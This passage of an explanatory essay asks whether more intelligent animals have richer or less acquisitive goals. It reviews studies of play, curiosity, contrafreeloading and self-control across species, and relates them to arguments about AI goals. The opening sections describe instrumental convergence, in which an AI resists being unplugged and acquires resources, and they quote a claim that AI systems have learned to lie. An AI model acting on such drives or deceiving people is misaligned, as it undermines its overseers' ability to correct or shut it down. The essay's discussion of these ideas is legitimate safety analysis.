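# Do More Intelligent Animals Have Richer or Less Acquisitive Goals, and Does It Matter for AI?

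## What the question asks and how it could be measured

Some writers think that more intelligent animals have more varied goals, and that those goals are less about acquiring food, territory and power. This is a claim about animal behaviour, but much of the interest in it comes from people who want to know what a very intelligent artificial intelligence (AI) would try to do. They look to animals because those are the intelligent agents people have known longest.

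The human record can make the prospect of more intelligent AI look grim. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, reports that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of living mammals and attributes this dominance to intelligence. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued from evolution that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate" and said that AI systems had already learned to lie. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) quotes the remark, calls it perhaps a skewed view of evolution, and traces the fear of AI to desire rather than intelligence.

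Other writers find biology reassuring. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that organisms' inherent values grew more complex as they evolved greater intelligence. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun wrote in their Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence "per se does not generate the drive for domination".

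Heylighen's claim is about how rich an animal's goals are, and Zador and LeCun's is about how acquisitive they are. Either could be true without the other. A motive is a lasting disposition to seek or avoid a kind of thing, and an agent has rich goals if it has many distinct motives, including some that do not aim at food, safety, territory or mating. Rich goals can still be acquisitive, as when a person loves music, friends and chess but also wants to own more and more property. Goals can also be narrow without being acquisitive. Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, describes solitary cactus bees that hatch with an inborn program for finding the flowers of a single cactus species, so their goals seem narrow, yet each bee takes almost nothing.

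### Final goals, instrumental goals and two theses

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues in order to reach another goal. If someone takes a second job to pay for a sailing boat, the job is an instrumental goal and sailing may be a final one. The same thing can be either kind of goal. Most people want money for what they can do with it, but a miser wants it for its own sake.

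In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) bases two theses on this distinction. He takes intelligence to be skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". For example, a highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom allows some weak constraints. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to build into one.

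In the paper's conclusion, Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence, a mind far beyond human abilities, would share the values people associate with wisdom, including scientific curiosity and "renunciation of material acquisitiveness". People who doubt that AI is dangerous often separate intelligence from goals just as sharply. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), dismissed the idea of robots deposing their masters, arguing that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself".

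Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. The claim comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a conference paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro on the "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have. He defined these as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) gives the example of a robot that cares only about winning chess games. The robot has reason to get computing power to run its algorithms, and money to buy chess books and tutors. It also has reason to stop anyone unplugging it, because it cannot win games while unplugged. Most of this reasoning would apply to other goals too. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the point about resources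 to the claim that if an agent wants to play good chess, and would play better with more resources, it should try to get them.

In Bostrom's version, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue instrumental values that raise their chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, and acquiring better technology and resources. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) draw a parallel with humans in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They say one can guess that a stranger values health and wealth, without knowing what the stranger cares about, because both help with almost anything.

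Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to fill in a tax return, for example, but no urge to do it. This distinction between urges and reasons also matters for animals. From here on, "acquisitive drive" means a motive to gain or keep resources, territory or rank for their own sake. An agent without such a drive may still acquire a great deal as a means to another goal.

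### Why a motive evolved and what the animal wants

The distinction between final and instrumental goals is easy to confuse with the one the biologist Ernst Mayr drew between the ultimate and proximate causes of behaviour. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* (2025) explains that proximate causes are the mechanisms that produce a behaviour in an individual, such as the individual's physiology, development and situation. Ultimate causes are the reproductive advantages that led natural selection to preserve the behaviour.

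Sex evolved because it produces offspring, but animals that mate do not necessarily want offspring. *Sex Differences in Sexual Motivation in Humans and Other Mammals* (2024) describes an incentive model in which sexual motivation is absent until an incentive activates it. For nonhuman animals, the incentive usually comes from a member of the same species and the other sex. An animal can respond to such a partner without knowing that mating leads to young. People who use contraception do know this, and they want sex while trying to prevent pregnancy.

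An ultimate cause is therefore different from a final goal, despite the similar names. Treating them as the same settles the question about intelligence before studying any animals, because if every motive "really" aims at reproduction, a bacterium and a chimpanzee share one goal and no amount of intelligence could enrich it. The opposite mistake is to assume that because a behaviour is useful, the animal does it for that use. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* (2021) treats play as repeated practice of a hard skill, such as hunting, that is useful later, but a kitten pouncing on string need not have later hunting in mind.

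### Measures of intelligence

Any claim that animals' goals change with intelligence needs a scale of intelligence, and researchers have not agreed on one. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, note that this definition applies equally well to humans and machines. It is less useful for animals such as crows, because nobody can test them in every environment. Dornhaus adds that one cognitive skill is a poor predictor of whether a species has others, so any single ranking of species is a simplification. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, object that comparative psychologists take concepts from human psychology and then score other species against them. They note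 that researchers call crows "feathered apes" but never describe apes by comparing them to crows.

In practice, biologists use stand-ins for intelligence, the simplest of which is absolute brain size. Researchers can weigh a preserved brain, fill an empty skull with sand or water to find its volume, or put a sedated animal in an MRI scanner, as *The endangered brain* describes. A larger brain has more tissue for solving problems, and *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* cites research that found a strong link between absolute brain size and both self-control and a combined score on several cognitive tests. But elephants and whales have much larger brains than humans and, according to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, devote more of that tissue to running the body.

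Relative brain size corrects for body size by comparing an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. On a common measure, the encephalization quotient, humans score seven when compared with other mammals and three when compared with other primates. But the quotient ranks capuchin monkeys and gorillas in the opposite order from their cognitive ability. It can also change when only body size has changed. *Why big brains?* cites evidence that changes in carnivores' brain size lagged behind changes in their body size over evolutionary time, so a lineage that has recently shrunk may seem more intelligent than it is.

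Neuron counts are a more direct measure of the brain's processing machinery. Crows and their relatives match much larger-brained primates on some tests, and *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* attributes this to the two groups having similar numbers of neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex. The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, is harder to explain. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports that its neocortex has twice as many neurons as a human's, so a simple count would rank it above every other species that researchers have examined. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) describes such counts as "noisy and still understudied predictors" of animal cognition.

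Problem-solving tests look at performance instead of anatomy, but they may not measure what they were designed to measure. In the cylinder task, an animal sees food inside a clear tube and has to go round to the open end instead of grabbing straight at it. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* reports that four parrot species did rather badly, even though their brains are large and dense with neurons and other parrots have done well on other tests, including tests of self-control. Brain measures may be poor predictors here, or the task may suit parrots badly.

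The choice of intelligence measure can change the result. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* reports that in primates, absolute brain size predicts test scores better than the encephalization quotient does, and body size appears to predict them better than either. It also describes the test data as neither accurate nor comprehensive. Among carnivores, both relative and absolute brain size were associated with success at opening a puzzle box. A trend in goals that appears under one measure but not another deserves little trust. Closely related species are also not independent pieces of evidence, because they share ancestry. A phylogenetic regression is a statistical comparison of species that accounts for this. The measure of intelligence must also exclude goals. If researchers count curiosity or playfulness as signs of intelligence, the claim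 that intelligent animals have richer goals becomes true by definition.

### What would count as richer goals

The most direct approach is to count motives, but the count depends on which list is used. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven describe seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) treats these as the base on which human thought and culture built human values. The psychometric study of human motives lists 15, each aimed at a different kind of result, such as eating nutritious food, winning recognition of one's status, or learning where the fruit trees are in blossom. A mouse and a human both have seven motives on Panksepp and Biven's list. Comparing the mouse's seven with the human's 15 makes goals seem to increase with intelligence, but only because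 the two counts come from different lists.

Researchers can instead measure how long animals with no urgent needs spend playing, exploring, or handling objects that bring no food. Interpreting these times is harder than recording them, because a well-fed animal has more time to spare whatever its goals. One participant in the discussion of *A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also objects that play and exploration may be means rather than ends. Another point raised in that discussion is that a smarter agent may have a richer conception of a goal without having a different goal.

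An animal's goals could also be called richer if it can learn to value a wider range of things. Dornhaus's bumble bees learn to get food from any type of flower, and from tunnels and mazes that scientists build, but this falls short of learning to value something new, because each new flower is only another way to get nectar and pollen. Better evidence would be an animal that keeps seeking a new thing after that thing has stopped leading to the old reward.

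Helping others can also be a sign of rich goals. Prosociality means acting to benefit another individual, and in most experiments the actor gives up little or nothing to do so. The act alone doesn't show whether the helper wanted the other's good or a favour in return. An animal's many motives also don't have to fit together. Coherence is how well an agent's behaviour can be described as the pursuit of one consistent set of goals, and an animal with many motives might score low on it.

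### What would count as less acquisitive goals

A species can be less acquisitive by having a weaker acquisitive drive, a lower share of effort (the fraction of its time or energy that it spends on gaining resources), or a lower total take (the absolute amount of resources that an animal, group or species uses). It can be less acquisitive in one of these senses and more so in another.

In an invented example, species A has 10 units of energy to spend each day and spends 90% of them on getting resources. Species B has 100 units and spends 50%. If each unit of energy brings in one unit of resources, species B gets 50 units a day and species A gets 9, even though B spends a smaller share of its energy on getting them.

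| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy spent per day | 10 | 100 |
| Share of effort | 90% | 50% |
| Energy left for everything else | 1 | 50 |
| Total take | 9 | 50 |

B is the less acquisitive species by share of effort, and it has 50 units a day left for play, company or anything else. But it also takes more than five times as much as A. A neighbour that lives on the same food will care about how much B takes, however B spends the rest of its day.

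Total take is the product of three quantities: energy spent, share of effort, and resources gained per unit of energy. A's share is 1.8 times B's, so B takes more than A whenever the product of its other two quantities is more than 1.8 times A's. Skill alone could make up for the smaller share. An animal with A's budget of 10 units and B's share of 50% would take 10 units, more than A's 9, if it were clever enough to gain two units of resources for each unit of energy.

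Neither figure measures the acquisitive drive. Species A may want no more food than it needs but live where food is scarce, while B may store food it never eats. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by giving each animal all the food it can use and watching whether it keeps gathering.

The total resources a species takes also depend on its population size and need not be related to intelligence. Dornhaus argues that the human effect on the planet is not clearly related to cognition. Cyanobacteria, which have no nervous system, gave the atmosphere its oxygen and caused a mass extinction in the process.

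## Comparisons across species of play, curiosity and brain size

If intelligence makes goals richer, species with larger brains should do more things that bring them no food, safety, territory or mates. Biologists have looked for this mainly in play and the exploration of new objects. This evidence bears on how rich an animal's goals are, but hardly at all on how acquisitive they are.

A simple plot of play against brain size, with one point for each species, can be badly misleading about whether the two increase together, because species that share ancestry are not independent data points.

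### Ancestry and phylogenetic regression

If the common ancestor of six cockatoo species had a large brain and playful young, the six may have inherited both traits. Counting them as six independent confirmations that large brains and play go together would overstate the evidence.

In an invented example, two lineages, A and B, separated 10 million years ago, and each split into two species 1 million years ago.

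| Species | Brain score | Minutes of play per day |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 9 |
| A2 | 12 | 8 |
| B1 | 2 | 3 |
| B2 | 4 | 2 |

An ordinary regression on these four species gives a correlation of 0.92, and each extra point of brain score goes with 0.68 more minutes of play. But within each pair of close relatives, the species with the larger brain plays less. The upward trend comes entirely from the difference between lineages A and B, which may have evolved only once and for reasons unrelated to brains.

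A phylogenetic regression starts with a dated family tree. From the tree, the researcher works out what fraction of its history each pair of species shares. A1 and A2 travelled together for 9 of the 10 million years, so their fraction is 0.9, while A1 and B1 have a fraction of 0. The researcher then fits a line of the usual form:

play = a + b × brain + e

The term e is the amount by which a species departs from the line. An ordinary regression assumes that the departures of different species are unrelated. A phylogenetic regression assumes that the correlation between two species' departures equals λ (lambda) times the fraction of evolutionary history they share. Researchers usually estimate λ, which runs from 0 to 1, from the data. At 0, the result is the same as an ordinary regression. At 1, the departures are correlated as they would be if they had built up by random drift along the branches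 of the evolutionary tree. Researchers then find the values of a and b that fit best given these correlations, so that agreement between close relatives counts for less than agreement between distant ones.

With λ at 1, the slope in the example falls from 0.68 to 0.07 and the correlation from 0.92 to 0.11.

An older method, independent contrasts, gives the same slope and makes it easier to see why. It replaces the four species with three differences: A1 against A2, B1 against B2, and lineage A's average against lineage B's. It then scales each difference by how long that difference had to build up. Two of the three differences go against the trend.

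### Play in mammals and birds

*Do big-brained animals play more?* (Iwaniuk, Nelson and Pellis, 2001) used independent contrasts to compare brain size and play in mammals. Across 15 orders, which are broad groups such as rodents and primates, those with larger brains had more playful species and more complex play. Comparisons of species within three orders, and within families where possible, showed no significant link among rodents or primates and inconsistent results among marsupials.

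The link disappeared among close relatives, which makes it harder to argue that intelligence itself enriches goals. Close relatives tend to have similar bodies, diets and ways of raising young, so comparing them comes nearest to isolating the effect of the brain.

Pellis and Iwaniuk (2004), in *Evolving a Playful Brain*, offer two explanations. The first is that large brains do not cause play. Big increases in brain size came with many other changes, and play may be a by-product of one of those. The second is that both measures are too crude, because "play" covers several different behaviours and whole-brain size does not show how much particular regions have grown.

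A third possibility is that close relatives may differ too little in brain size for a link to show. *Brains, tools, innovation and biogeography in crows and ravens* reports no link between brain size and either tool use or innovation in a phylogenetic regression within a single genus, *Corvus*. But all the species seemed to have about the same brain size relative to their bodies, so there was little variation to analyze. This explanation is weaker for primates, an order that includes both lemurs and apes.

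Pellis and Iwaniuk conclude from some of the evidence for their second explanation that different types of play have distinct motives. Drugs that act on the brain's opioid system changed how much marmosets played together but not how much they played with objects or ran and leapt about. Among children aged three to five, those who played alone a lot were neither more nor less likely to play a lot with others. Dogs that live with other dogs play more with people than dogs that don't, which would be surprising if one kind of play satisfied the appetite for another. A species with three types of play may therefore have richer goals than a species with one, even if both spend the same amount of time playing.

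The same paper reports that in a captive group of small-clawed otters, object play increased before the afternoon feed and social play increased after it. As feeding time approached, the otters collected objects, carried them around, broke up the larger ones and chewed the pieces as if they were prey, but did not swallow them. Object play in carnivores seems to draw on the motive for finding food, so it is weak evidence of a motive unrelated to food.

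Kerney, Smaers and colleagues (2017), in *The coevolution of play and the cortico-cerebellar system in primates*, studied particular brain regions instead of whole brains. For eight primate species, they compared the percentage of time spent on play with the relative size of regions that work together in planning and complex action, including the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain and the rear part of the cerebellum. In phylogenetic regressions, the size of the prefrontal cortex accounted for 74% of the variation in play time and the rear cerebellum for 84%. The best combination, the rear cerebellum with association areas of the cortex outside the prefrontal region, accounted for 93%. Two control regions, one for vision and one for basic movement, accounted for less than 4% each.

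These figures are striking, but they come from only eight species. The estimate of λ was 0 in all the significant regressions, which made them equivalent to ordinary regressions on eight points, and so few species give little information for estimating λ. The play figures also mixed wild and captive animals, which different teams had observed in different ways. In a second analysis, Kerney and colleagues sorted 12 species by how often adults play together. The prefrontal cortex was again larger in the most playful species than in the least playful, but the cerebellum, the best single predictor in the first analysis, showed no difference. An earlier paper, *Brain system size and adult–adult play in primates*, notes that the relative size of the neocortex, the outer layer that includes the prefrontal region, does not predict how common play is in primates or marsupials. The evidence linking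 play to particular brain regions is therefore promising but not yet secure.

The evidence from birds looks stronger, but only if shared ancestry is ignored. Kaplan (2020), in *Play behaviour, not tool using, relates to brain mass*, compared 35 Australian bird species that play with 42 that apparently do not. The two groups had similar average body weights (381 grams for the players and 403 grams for the others), but the players' brains averaged 7.3 grams and the others' 3.6. The 19 species that play socially had the largest brains relative to body size. Species that use tools had no larger brains than species that do not, which surprised Kaplan because biologists often treat tool use as a sign of intelligence.

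Kaplan compared group averages without allowing for shared ancestry. As a precaution, Kaplan analysed parrots (including cockatoos) separately from all other birds, and the difference appeared in both groups, though less clearly. But the parrot species are still not independent of one another. Ten of the species that Kaplan lists as players belong to two genera, six to the cockatoo genus *Cacatua* and four to the rosellas, *Platycercus*. A phylogenetic regression would treat each set as little more than one or two cases.

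Kaplan's measure of relative brain size, the logarithm of brain mass divided by the logarithm of body mass, adds to the doubt. With masses in grams, a bird with a one-gram brain scores zero whether it weighs 20 grams or 200. The published averages are also hard to reconcile. Players as a whole average 0.28, but parrots that play average 0.33 and other players 1.22, and a combined average cannot be lower than both of its parts. The large gap in absolute brain mass between players and non-players does not depend on this ratio, so players in this sample probably do have bigger brains. However, the gap does not show how many times play and bigger brains evolved together.

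### Curiosity and fear of novelty

Play and curiosity are both ways for an animal to spend time on something other than its needs. *The role of exploration and exploitation in primate communication* cites evidence that some great apes explore new objects of no value to them solely to find out about them, which would make curiosity a motive in its own right. But most experiments cannot separate curiosity from other motives, because an animal's reaction to something new depends on both attraction and fear. *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans' curiosity* distinguishes attraction to novelty (neophilia), fear of it (neophobia), and exploration, meaning how intensively and in how many ways an animal investigates. A bold animal may still ignore a new object because it isn't interested in it.

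The classic comparison is a 1966 study of zoo animals by Stephen Glickman and Richard Sroges. They gave animals of more than 100 species wooden blocks, steel chain, dowels, rubber tubing and a crumpled ball of paper, and recorded how much each animal looked at or handled them. Primates and carnivores responded most and reptiles least. According to Improbable Research's *How curious is the kangaroo (and other animals)* (2015), the objects were roughly scaled to the animal's size, and nobody had yet replicated the study.

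That ranking roughly matches the popular idea of which animals are clever. It compares a few large branches of the family tree and predates independent contrasts by almost two decades, so it has the same weakness as the invented example. The test also favours animals with hands or paws, since an animal like a snake has few ways to show interest in a length of chain.

A smaller zoo study fits the ranking less well. In *Curious creatures*, Hall, Melfi and colleagues (2018) presented new objects to six species, including ring-tailed lemurs, little penguins and red-tailed black cockatoos. The cockatoos and the Barbary sheep did not interact with the objects, yet Kaplan lists the same cockatoo species as playful. The cockatoos were only a handful of birds in one zoo and may just have been nervous, but the result suggests that playfulness and interest in new objects need not go together.

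The largest study of fear of novelty comes from the ManyBirds Project, a collaboration between 77 institutions in 24 countries. Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, tested 1,439 birds of 136 species from 25 orders. They gave each bird familiar food, once by itself and once beside a colourful object a third to a half the bird's size. They measured fear by how much longer the bird took to touch the food when the object was there. Their statistical model accounted for how closely the species were related.

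Diet and migration best predicted how long the birds hesitated. Birds hesitated about 62 seconds less for each additional category of food their species eats. Non-migrants hesitated about 136 seconds less than migrants, which Miller and colleagues attribute to the risks of passing through unfamiliar places. Body mass made no detectable difference. The researchers did not test brain size, so their results are not evidence for or against a link with intelligence. But the results do offer an ordinary reason why some animals seem more open to new things than others. A bird that eats many kinds of food gains by approaching things it does not recognise, so its boldness may be a way of getting food.

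Large-brained birds also differ in how they react to new objects. *Development of cognition in corvids*, a review of research on the crow family, describes a study in which species that live in cities, family groups or large flocks were less afraid of new objects than related species were.

### Play without a large brain

The strongest challenge to a simple link between play and intelligence comes from animals that few people would think of as playful. To recognise play in a turtle or a wasp, a biologist needs a definition that does not depend on the animal seeming to have fun. In *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, Burghardt (2010) proposes five criteria, all of which a behaviour must meet to count as play. It does not fully serve survival in the setting where it occurs. It is spontaneous or rewarding in itself. It differs from the serious version of the same behaviour, for example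 by being exaggerated or incomplete. The animal repeats it, but not rigidly. The animal begins it when well fed, healthy and free from serious stress.

By these criteria, Burghardt finds play in several groups only distantly related to mammals and birds. Octopuses have repeatedly used their water jets to bounce floating balls. Some fish push balls around and balance sticks on their snouts, and two freshwater stingrays will play keep-away with a ball that sinks. A Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington shook old shoes as a dog would, without trying to eat them, and took notebooks from a keeper's pocket. Experiments at Queen Mary University of London, published in 2022, added bumblebees to the list. The bees repeatedly rolled small wooden balls without a food reward, and later preferred a chamber of the same colour as the one where they had found balls. The preference is the more important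 result because it suggests that rolling the balls was itself rewarding.

So an animal does not need a large brain to have at least one motive with no apparent useful goal. Larger brains may still make play more frequent or more elaborate. Burghardt notes that most species in these groups have never been recorded at play, and *How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain* describes play as fairly common in many mammal lineages, less common in birds and rare in amphibians, reptiles and fish. Octopuses have very large brains for invertebrates, so they may even support the trend, but bees and wasps are harder to fit into it.

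Burghardt's own explanation, surplus resource theory, gives intelligence a minor role. It holds that animals play when they have more resources than they need to survive. *Play, Playfulness, Creativity and Innovation* (2013) lists four conditions from the theory: enough energy for vigorous activity, protection from serious stress and food shortage, enough arousal to use the surplus, and some likely benefit from the experience. Burghardt got the idea from reptiles. Most young reptiles have no parents to feed and guard them, and a reptile's metabolic rate averages about a tenth of a typical mammal's. On this view, reptiles play little because they seldom have surplus resources.

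There is widespread evidence that food shortage reduces or stops play, as the theory predicts. But this prediction is partly true by definition, because Burghardt's fifth criterion for play requires the animal to be well fed and unstressed. A starving animal that chased its tail would not count as playing. The theory's predictions about which healthy animals will play most are more informative.

If the theory is right, intelligence may affect play only indirectly. A clever forager finishes feeding early and has time to spare, but clever and dull animals alike may already have the motive to play. The theory also gives no reason to expect playful species to take less, since an animal can play only if it or its parents have gained more than it needs to survive.

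### Other explanations for the link

A correlation across species shows that two traits tend to occur together. If it holds up in a phylogenetic regression, that suggests the traits have tended to change together in separate lineages, which is better evidence that they are linked. It still does not show whether large brains led to play, play led to large brains, or some other trait led to both. Experiments that alter brain size, such as tests of exploration in fish bred for larger brains, come closer to answering that question.

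Energy is a likely common cause of large brains and vigorous play. Across many mammals, species with large brains for their size also have high maximum metabolic rates for their size, even after researchers allow for ancestry. A species that can sustain hard exercise also has the energy for vigorous play, whatever its brain does. Body size is a further complication, because there is no single correct way to adjust for it. Deaner and colleagues (2000), in *Comparative tests of primate cognition*, tried three methods of scaling brain regions to body size. With one method, social group size predicted neocortex size better than the area over which the animals range. With the other two, the better predictor varied between group size and range area, and the researchers found no good reason to prefer any of the three methods. Diet and social life are also possible common causes, since Grabowski,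 Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, found that both influenced the evolution of primate brains.

Long childhoods could also explain much of the pattern. Young animals play more than adults, and large-brained species take longer to grow up. Kaplan reports that large-brained birds spend about a fifth of their lives between leaving the nest and maturity, much of it under their parents' protection. The social players in that sample lived for 47 years on average and the non-players for 17. A flock of cockatoos will therefore probably include more juveniles, and more play, than a flock of quail. Age can distort tests of curiosity in the same way. *The temporal dependence of exploration on neotic style in birds* describes an experiment in which carrion crows seemed more exploratory than several other species, but juvenile crows accounted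 for the result. When the researchers compared ages instead of species, juveniles explored more than adults.

*A comparative analysis of play behaviour in primates and carnivores* reports that species whose young are well developed at birth play more than species whose young are born helpless, even though the brains of well-developed newborns have less left to grow. Childhood therefore does not fully explain why some species play more than others.

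Captivity may also distort these comparisons. Zoo and laboratory animals have food, safety and plenty of time, the conditions in which surplus resource theory predicts play. Captive orangutans are generally much less afraid of new things than wild ones. Goffin's cockatoos, parrots from Indonesia, make and use tools in the laboratory, but Kaplan notes that a long study of wild birds by the same laboratory found no tool use. Much of what biologists know about play in parrots comes from captive birds, and about 90% of the birds in the ManyBirds study lived in laboratories or zoos. If people prefer to keep and watch clever species, captivity will make those species seem more playful than they are in the wild.

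Among wild animals too, scientists have spent far more hours watching apes, ravens and dolphins than shrews, and a species counts as playful only if someone has seen it play and recorded it. Kaplan may therefore class a bird as a non-player only because nobody has reported it playing. Kaplan also dropped almost half of the original 145 species because data on their lifespan or play were missing, so the remaining birds were probably the better-known ones. A researcher can correct for this bias by adding the number of published studies of each species to the regression, but neither Kaplan nor Kerney and colleagues report doing so.

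Finally, even if animals with larger brains do play more, their play may be training for competition. Young female paper wasps have brief play fights some months before they fight in earnest over territory. *The play fever*, a study of how play spreads within groups of apes, notes that in many social species play lets animals compete with less risk of injury. According to *Pattern of play behavior*, a paper on infant langur monkeys, play can also build alliances that later improve access to food and mates. Members of a more playful species might therefore grow up to be better at taking things from others.

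There is little direct evidence that play evolved as training. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, a study of wild orangutans, calls it notoriously difficult to work out how play affects survival and reproduction. Even if play did evolve as training, that would be its evolutionary cause, and a wasp in a play fight need not want territory. But if the training explanation is right, more play in a species is not evidence that the species is less acquisitive. Training explains less well the customs with no evident use that some wild animals learn from one another as adults.

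## Choice experiments on working for food, waiting and helping others

Records of play show what animals do with spare time, but seldom what they would give up to play. In a choice experiment, the researcher decides what the animal must do or give up for each option and what it gets in return. Researchers have offered many species choices between working for food and eating the same food free, between a small reward now and a larger one later, and between feeding only themselves and feeding a companion too.

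### Working for food that is free

In 1963 the psychologist Glen Jensen reported that rats trained to press a bar for food pellets often kept pressing it when the cage also held a dish of the same pellets. The more rewarded presses a rat had made before the test, the more it preferred the bar. Jensen called eating from the dish "freeloading", so working for food that is also available free became known as "contrafreeloading". The behavior puzzles biologists because standard foraging theory predicts that an animal will get the most food for the least effort, so it will finish the free food first.

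Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload*, tabulate results for 21 kinds of animal, including humans. They distinguish preferring to work for food over taking free food from being willing to work, which means working for some food before the free food is gone. Almost every species was willing. Starlings, crows, giraffes and Siamese fighting fish also preferred to work, while cats preferred free food. Studies of rats, pigs and chickens have had conflicting results. For chimpanzees and three species of macaque, researchers have assessed only willingness.

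This list does not follow any obvious ranking by intelligence. A fighting fish has a far smaller brain than a cat, yet the fish preferred to work and the cat did not. The comparison is loose, because some researchers recorded which feeder an animal approached first, others how much it ate from each, and others how long it stayed nearby. Close relatives also differ, probably for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. White Leghorn hens contrafreeload less than red jungle fowl, their wild ancestors, perhaps because wild birds have more need to explore.

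Rothkoff and colleagues tested 38 pet dogs at home. At each of ten meals, the owner put half the food on a plastic tray and hid the rest in a snuffle mat, a mat of fleece strips that a dog searches with its nose. The dogs were willing to use the mat while food remained on the tray, but they did not prefer it. Dogs whose owners rated them as heavier for their build more often went to the mat first.

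In *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food over food that requires effort*, Delgado, Han and Bain (2021) gave 17 pet cats a similar choice between food on a tray and food in a puzzle that the cats had to empty with their paws. No cat ate more from the puzzle than from the tray, and eight ate less than a tenth of the food in the puzzle. The four cats that used the puzzle most got between 43% and 50% of their food from it, but they also ate most of the food they were offered. Delgado and colleagues suggest that cats save energy wherever they can, and cite research in which feral cats were inactive almost 90% of the time and hunted less than 1% of the time.

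In *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)*, Smith, Bastos and colleagues (2022) tested eight kea, a playful parrot from New Zealand, and compared them with four grey parrots from an earlier study. Each bird chose between an open cup and a cup with a lid it had to pop off. The researchers varied the foods (fat, hazelnut and sultanas) to create three types of trial.

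| Type of trial | Food under the lid | Food in the open cup | Times each kea chose the lid, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated | Preferred | Less preferred | 30 to 35 |
| Classic | Same as open cup | Same as lidded cup | 14 to 18 |
| Super | Less preferred | Preferred | 0 to 6 |

Only the classic trials repeat Jensen's choice, because in the calculated trials working got the birds better food, so an efficient forager might well do it. In the classic trials, the eight kea chose the lid 44% of the time overall, and no individual bird clearly differed from chance, although Rothkoff and colleagues list kea as preferring to work. Three of the grey parrots chose the lid 26% to 36% of the time, and the fourth chose it 87% of the time.

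Smith and colleagues predicted that kea would work more than grey parrots, because kea play more and might treat popping a lid as a game. One kea, Bruce, gave this idea some support in the cup test, opening the lid in 18 classic trials and leaving the food uneaten in 13 of them. But when offered a walnut in its shell and one without, kea chose the nut in its shell in only 13 of 160 trials, while two of five grey parrots preferred to crack their own. With so few birds, it is hard to conclude more than that each seemed to like some tasks and not others.

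The main rival explanation is that the animal is gathering information. Free food may run out, and an animal that keeps sampling other places learns where it could eat next. If so, hungry animals should contrafreeload less, because they need food now more than information about later meals. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)*, offered 12 budgerigars food that was open, covered with wood shavings, or covered with shavings and sealed under plastic wrap. When the alternative was free food, the birds spent a smaller share of their time at the sealed container after four or eight hours without food. But hunger also reduces play, so this result fits either explanation.

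The two explanations may be compatible. Perhaps natural selection favoured animals that enjoy searching because searching tends to reveal food. Information would then be the ultimate cause of the behaviour, while the animal itself simply likes to search. Research on captive grey parrots suggests this. Wild parrots spend four to six hours a day finding and handling food, while captive ones usually finish eating in less than an hour. In *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage in Healthy and Feather Damaging Grey Parrots*, Van Zeeland, Schoemaker and Lumeij (2023) offered 21 captive birds the same pellets in open bowls and in pipes, from which the birds had to extract them. All 21 used the pipes, but the ten that habitually damaged their own feathers used them less than the healthy birds did.

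If parrots value foraging for its own sake, they have a motive beyond hunger. But this doesn't make them less acquisitive, because the extra motive is a liking for the activity that brings in resources. A parrot that works for a pellet it could have had without working spends a larger share of its effort on food without getting more food.

### Self-control and waiting

*The Evolution of Self-Control* by MacLean and colleagues (2014) is the largest comparison of self-control across species. They tested 567 animals of 36 species, including apes, monkeys, lemurs, dogs, rodents, elephants and birds, on two tasks. In the cylinder task, the food is inside a clear tube. In the A-not-B task, the animal finds food in the same container several times, then watches the experimenter move the food to a different container. It has to look in the new container instead of going back to the old one.

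After allowing for shared ancestry, MacLean and colleagues found that absolute brain volume best predicted success, explaining considerably more of the variation between species than brain volume corrected for body mass. Among primates, species that eat a wider range of foods also did better, but species that live in larger groups did not.

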